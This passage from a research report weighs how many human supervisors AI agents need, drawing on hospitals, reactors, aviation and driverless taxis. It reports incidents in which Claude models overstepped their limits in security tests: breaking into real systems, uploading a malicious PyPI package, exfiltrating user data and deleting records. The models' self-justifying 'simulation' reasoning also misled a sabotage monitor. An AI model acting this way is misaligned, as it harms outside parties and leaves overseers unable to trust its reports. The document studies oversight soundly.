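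Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a more reassuring result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, linked the answers to official records, and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. But the study mainly follows people who have jobs, so it is a weak test of whether employers have stopped hiring newcomers. Its surveys also ended in 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

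He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by about 27% among ordinary engineers and 42% among seniors, and the differences between engineering grades were not statistically significant. These results also give companies little reason to stop hiring juniors on the grounds that AI makes only experienced people more productive. However, the researchers measured output by counting changes submitted, and an extra change from a junior may take a senior longer to check.

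Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell in autumn 2026. Students may already be reacting to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, as journalists have suggested, but enrolment figures do not record students' reasons, and the field had grown unusually fast before the decline. Students who started a four-year degree this autumn will graduate in 2030. If they then take six years to become senior engineers, the decline will not reduce the supply of senior engineers until about 2036. By then, coding agents may need far less human review than they do now, or may be producing far more code for people to check.

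## What the cases share and whether it carries over to AI agents

In each of the eight cases, a few people supervise machines, patients or other people's work and have to correct failures. The cases differ widely in how much one person covers and how long that person has to act:

| Case | Supervision ratio | Who is senior | Time to act | Typical failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
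| Bedside alarms | 1–4 patients per nurse | Experienced nurse, doctor | About a minute for the frailest | Real alarm lost among thousands | Moderate: filmed responses, few real alarms |
| Intensive care and surgery | 24 beds per intensivist at night; 1–4 rooms per anaesthesiologist | Specialist doctor | Minutes in surgery, often longer in intensive care | Two patients need the same doctor | Strongest: a randomised trial, a large matched study |
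| Chemical plants | Up to 3 units per operator | Shift supervisor, engineer | Minutes to hours | Alarm flood, missed diagnosis | Weak: accident inquiries |
| Reactors | 4 staff for one reactor; 3 for 12 small ones | Senior operator, technical advisor | An hour or more | Wrong diagnosis | Weak: one accident, short simulator trials |
| Airliners | 2 pilots per aircraft | Captain | Seconds to minutes | Nobody challenges the captain's error | Moderate: accident records, simulators |
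| Driverless taxis | About 43 cars per remote agent | Event Response Team | Seconds, longer if the car can wait | Many cars need help at once | Weak: company figures, one blackout |
| Coding agents | Often one agent per developer | Often nobody | Unlimited before approval, seconds after | Developer approves a dangerous command | Moderate: one large company experiment |
| Code sign-off | Not public at Amazon | Senior engineer | Until release | Hurried or bypassed approval | Weak: press reports, another company's records |

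The time operators have to respond in an emergency explains these staffing ratios better than the degree of automation does. An airliner mostly flies itself, yet it carries two pilots, because they may have only seconds to act. NuScale's operators would have far longer, and three of them may run 12 reactors. Eight cases can only suggest this pattern, because law, cost and labour disputes also affected crew sizes.

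### The argument for transfer

The argument that these cases hold lessons for AI agents has four premises:

1. A person can attend to only so much at once, and attention declines with use.
2. When real faults are rare, most warnings require no action, so the important ones are hard to spot.
3. Machines tend to need help at the same time.
4. People lose skills that they rarely use.

If all four premises hold, a team large enough for an average day may be too small and too out of practice to handle a serious failure. None of the premises is specific to hospitals or refineries.

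The best evidence about attention comes from Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Patients whose anaesthesiologist covered more rooms had a higher complication rate, which is consistent with that result. The nursing evidence is weaker because the larger Philadelphia study found no effect from recent non-actionable alarms.

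That study is also the clearest example of how people miss rare faults, since almost none of its alarms needed action. But failures are also missed for other reasons. At Three Mile Island and Texas City, the operators' main problem was a misleading instrument reading.

Demand on staff surged with the taxis during the San Francisco blackout, in operating rooms at the start of the day and in the Milford Haven control room. Neither of the coding cases includes such a surge, so the premise that surges also occur with AI agents is still an inference from other settings.

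Fading skill has the least direct support. Longford's engineers lost their close knowledge of the plant after they moved away, but none of the eight cases includes a test of supervisors' skills before and after automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and pattern recognition. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding does not show that a supervisor will fail in an emergency, because the brain may simply do less while it has help.

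The argument also assumes that a person must do the checking. When a computer can do it reliably, the limits on human attention matter much less. AI agents differ from the older machines in this and several other ways, some of which make supervision easier.

### Speed

AI agents can produce work much faster than anyone can read it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The agents took about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds per message, keeping up would have taken 85 people reading without a break.

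The messages were a small part of the output. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text. If a token is three-quarters of a word and people read 250 words a minute, reading everything would have taken about 74,000 people the full 88 hours.

OpenAI's staff supervised groups of agents instead. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these to the others. A research director works in much the same way. So few people could supervise so many agents partly because a mistake in a proof hurts nobody and a computer could check the result.

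Supervisors sometimes have time to intervene, however. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have been ample time for a supervisor to step in. Anthropic identified three of the incidents afterwards by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

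### Whether anyone can undo the error

People can often undo software mistakes of a kind that would be permanent in a refinery, as when Railway recovered PocketOS's deleted database. An agent that works on copies of files, with regular backups, may need far less supervision than one that works on the originals.

An error is harder to undo once its effects spread outside the organisation. In the worst incident Anthropic assessed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. A backup can restore deleted records, but nobody can reliably recall data copied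 elsewhere.

The people who could limit this damage worked for PyPI and the affected companies, so extra supervisors at Anthropic could not have repaired it alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that controls move out of an organisation's reach as its agents deal with outsiders. A company could therefore concentrate its supervisors on actions that reach outside the company, such as publishing software or sending data, and hold those actions until someone has checked them.

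### Whether copies fail together

A second machine or supervisor helps most when it fails independently of the first. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten need help each day, and the number rarely exceeds 20. If they all fail from one shared cause, none need help on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 need it on the remaining day. The average is ten a day either way, but a team that can handle 20 could not handle all 1,000 at once.

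Copies of a model have the same training, so they seem likely to fail in the same ways, though the evidence is thin. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four runs attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the test's fictional target. All four had the same faulty set-up, which could also explain why they failed alike. Something went wrong in every one of these runs, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

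Anthropic later reran the model's next step from the point where the model first found the company's system, and it held back about 17% of the time. At that rate, four independent runs would all go ahead about 47% of the time. A strong shared tendency was enough to produce the same result across the copies, even if they did not behave identically.

A different model can be a better check than another copy of the same model, but not reliably. When Anthropic reran the PyPI incident from the moment Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 always declined. But at a key point in another incident, involving an internal research model, Opus 5 almost never declined. The reruns covered only one step and used only Anthropic's models, so they are weak evidence of how independent another company's model would be.

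### Work that a computer can check

The Navier–Stokes agents needed little human checking because mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that checks whether each step follows from the rules. OpenAI then had a model translate the proof into Lean and verify it, which took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Lean's checks do not become less thorough as the number of proofs grows.

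A person still has to confirm that the Lean code states the theorem that the paper claims to prove. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. But according to a passage from the same post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean was only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code stated these main results, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could have been misled about one theorem in eight.

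Someone also has to check what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few nonsensical lines that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The trick relied on two parts of Lean producing different results for the same text, a flaw its developers have since fixed. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, and this proof's list included an unusual one. Checking the list is a small job but requires a reviewer who knows which assumptions are normal, so a few knowledgeable people can supervise a very large amount of work here.

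Most software can be checked more objectively than a matter of opinion, but less conclusively than a proof. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that agents do well in programming because programs can test the output and errors surface quickly. They struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

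### Work that only experts can judge

No program can test whether a research plan is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study then kept only confident judgements and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

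The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. A model that guessed at random would reach 60% about 4% of the time, and several models took the test, so even the best score may be partly due to luck. However, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

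The human results matter just as much for staffing, because a single senior reviewer's verdict on an ordinary proposal is a weak guide to what another would decide. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% for confident judgements made after discussion. Baig and colleagues measured this between researchers from separate discussions, so the rise did not come simply from one person persuading another. Agreement reached 77% only after they selected the clearest pairs. The better judgements also took more of the experts' time, since four researchers assessed each set of proposals.

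Good presentation can make an AI agent's work harder to judge. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing who wrote each one, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A hurried supervisor who judges proposals by how well they read would miss much of the gap in expected success.

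### When the agent's reasoning misleads the supervisor

Unlike a faulty gauge, an AI agent can produce reasons for accepting a wrong conclusion. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. In September, the company said it should not have based such strong claims on what the models had written.

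Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments with the transcripts. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the signs of a real system clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete its task.

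The reasoning also misled an automated supervisor. Anthropic gave the transcript to a monitoring model designed to flag sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when Mythos 5's reasoning was removed, but about 1% when it was included, because the claim that everything was simulated made the actions seem permissible.

Hiding an agent's reasoning only partly solves the problem, though. The same monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was causing. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and send the cases where they disagree to a person. This would catch more incidents but also create more false alarms for that person to review.

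Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, which makes them more relevant to ordinary supervision, because an agent's account can mislead a supervisor even without evidence that the agent was hiding anything. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it left out a separate incident that British government testers had reported. It has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four. Anthropic also considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack a computer system, and says that filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

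The problem is simpler with driverless taxis, because remote human agents see a situation only when the car requests help. With language models, the effect could also grow over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve fluent explanations, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and further training makes the explanations more persuasive. Nobody has yet measured such a loop in supervised agents, but the possibility gives companies a reason to compare approvals with an independent measure of whether the work was right.

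### Better human oversight or less reliance on it

People who want better human oversight emphasise the conditions in which supervisors work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and knowledge it requires, and that developers and employers can counteract this. For example, reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or regularly do some of the underlying work without AI. Employers could also plant errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

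Few employers in the eight cases directly measured failure correction. Planting errors would do this, but estimating one reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points can take nearly 100 planted errors, and each adds to the reviewer's work. The paper also warns that employers could use such monitoring to rate workers' performance.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The people overseeing a system need a way to intervene, enough information to judge its decisions, the authority to override them and the intention to do the job properly. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they were overworked, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. Hiring more advisers would have eased the workload but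 would not have given them more authority.

Sceptics think the volume of work will overwhelm human reviewers even in good conditions. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, describes approval requests as a queue that people learn to clear. It recommends having software enforce limits that people set in advance, and keeping a record of what the agent did. Others expect better-trained AI models to make human oversight unnecessary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. It adds that users often prefer agreeable, confident answers, so training on their ratings may make errors harder to notice.

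The evidence favours the sceptics on approving individual actions. Even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and nobody could have followed the Navier–Stokes agents message by message. But the testers had none of the help that advocates of better oversight propose, so the experiment does not show that such help would fail.

Limits set in advance can also fail. Anthropic's security tests relied on one, and a configuration error removed it. Someone has to test such limits and notice when they stop working. Both sides accept that agents need limits, but they mainly disagree about whether people should also follow the work as it happens. Doing so seems feasible for one agent changing a live database. With 10,000 agents, people can follow only samples, summaries and final results, and software will probably write the summaries.

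### European oversight duties and reactor rules

The EU's AI Act requires competent supervisors for high-risk AI systems but rarely specifies how many. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises it, supervisors must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and override it. They must also guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. Organisations that use these systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The main exception on numbers is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

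The EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and justice, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). By contrast, the American staffing rule for reactors has been in force since 1984, and Part 53 since April 2026.

A single minimum headcount would make little sense for everything the AI Act covers. But a rule about competence alone could leave one well-qualified person with 600 decisions to review in a day. If a proper review takes six minutes, that is 60 hours of work, or 11 reviewers if each spends 70% of an eight-hour day reviewing. A regulator could calculate the headcount from the volume of decisions and the time each one needs. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, though its guidance is not a legal interpretation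 of the Act.

The EU could also borrow Part 53's approach and ask each company to propose a team and show that it can handle a surge. This would be harder for AI agents than for reactors, whose designs change slowly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for agents. A new model could make an approved staffing plan obsolete within weeks. A plan might last longer if it set conditions on measurable quantities, such as peak requests per hour and the share of planted errors that supervisors catch. Regulators would still need the expertise to check those figures, and Gardhouse and colleagues say governments are struggling to provide it.

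These duties would not apply to many agents, because the Act does not automatically treat an AI agent as high-risk. An agent can be high-risk only if it is part of a product that EU safety law covers or its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas. A coding agent that maintains a shop's website would probably meet neither condition, so its owner could leave one tired developer in charge of it even after 2028.
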